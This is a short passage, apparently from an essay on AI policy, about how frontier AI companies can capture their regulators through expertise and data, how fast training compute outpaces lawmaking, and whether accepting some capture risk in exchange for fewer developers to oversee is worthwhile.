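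Companies can gain influence without threatening anyone, because they have most of the experts, the best models and the internal data that regulators need. An authority that has to learn the technology from the companies it supervises will tend to see the risks as they do. The technology can also change a lot while a law is being made. CFG notes that the AI Act took over three years to pass, and if frontier training compute grew fivefold a year, it increased about 125-fold in that time.

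Barnett considers company influence reversible but the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. If he is right, a government might reasonably accept some risk of capture in exchange for having fewer developers to watch. However, the voters and legislators who would have to reverse the capture are the people the companies would be trying to influence. Accepting that risk is safer if the state has its own testers and chips, and at least one alternative supplier, before it needs to refuse a company something important.
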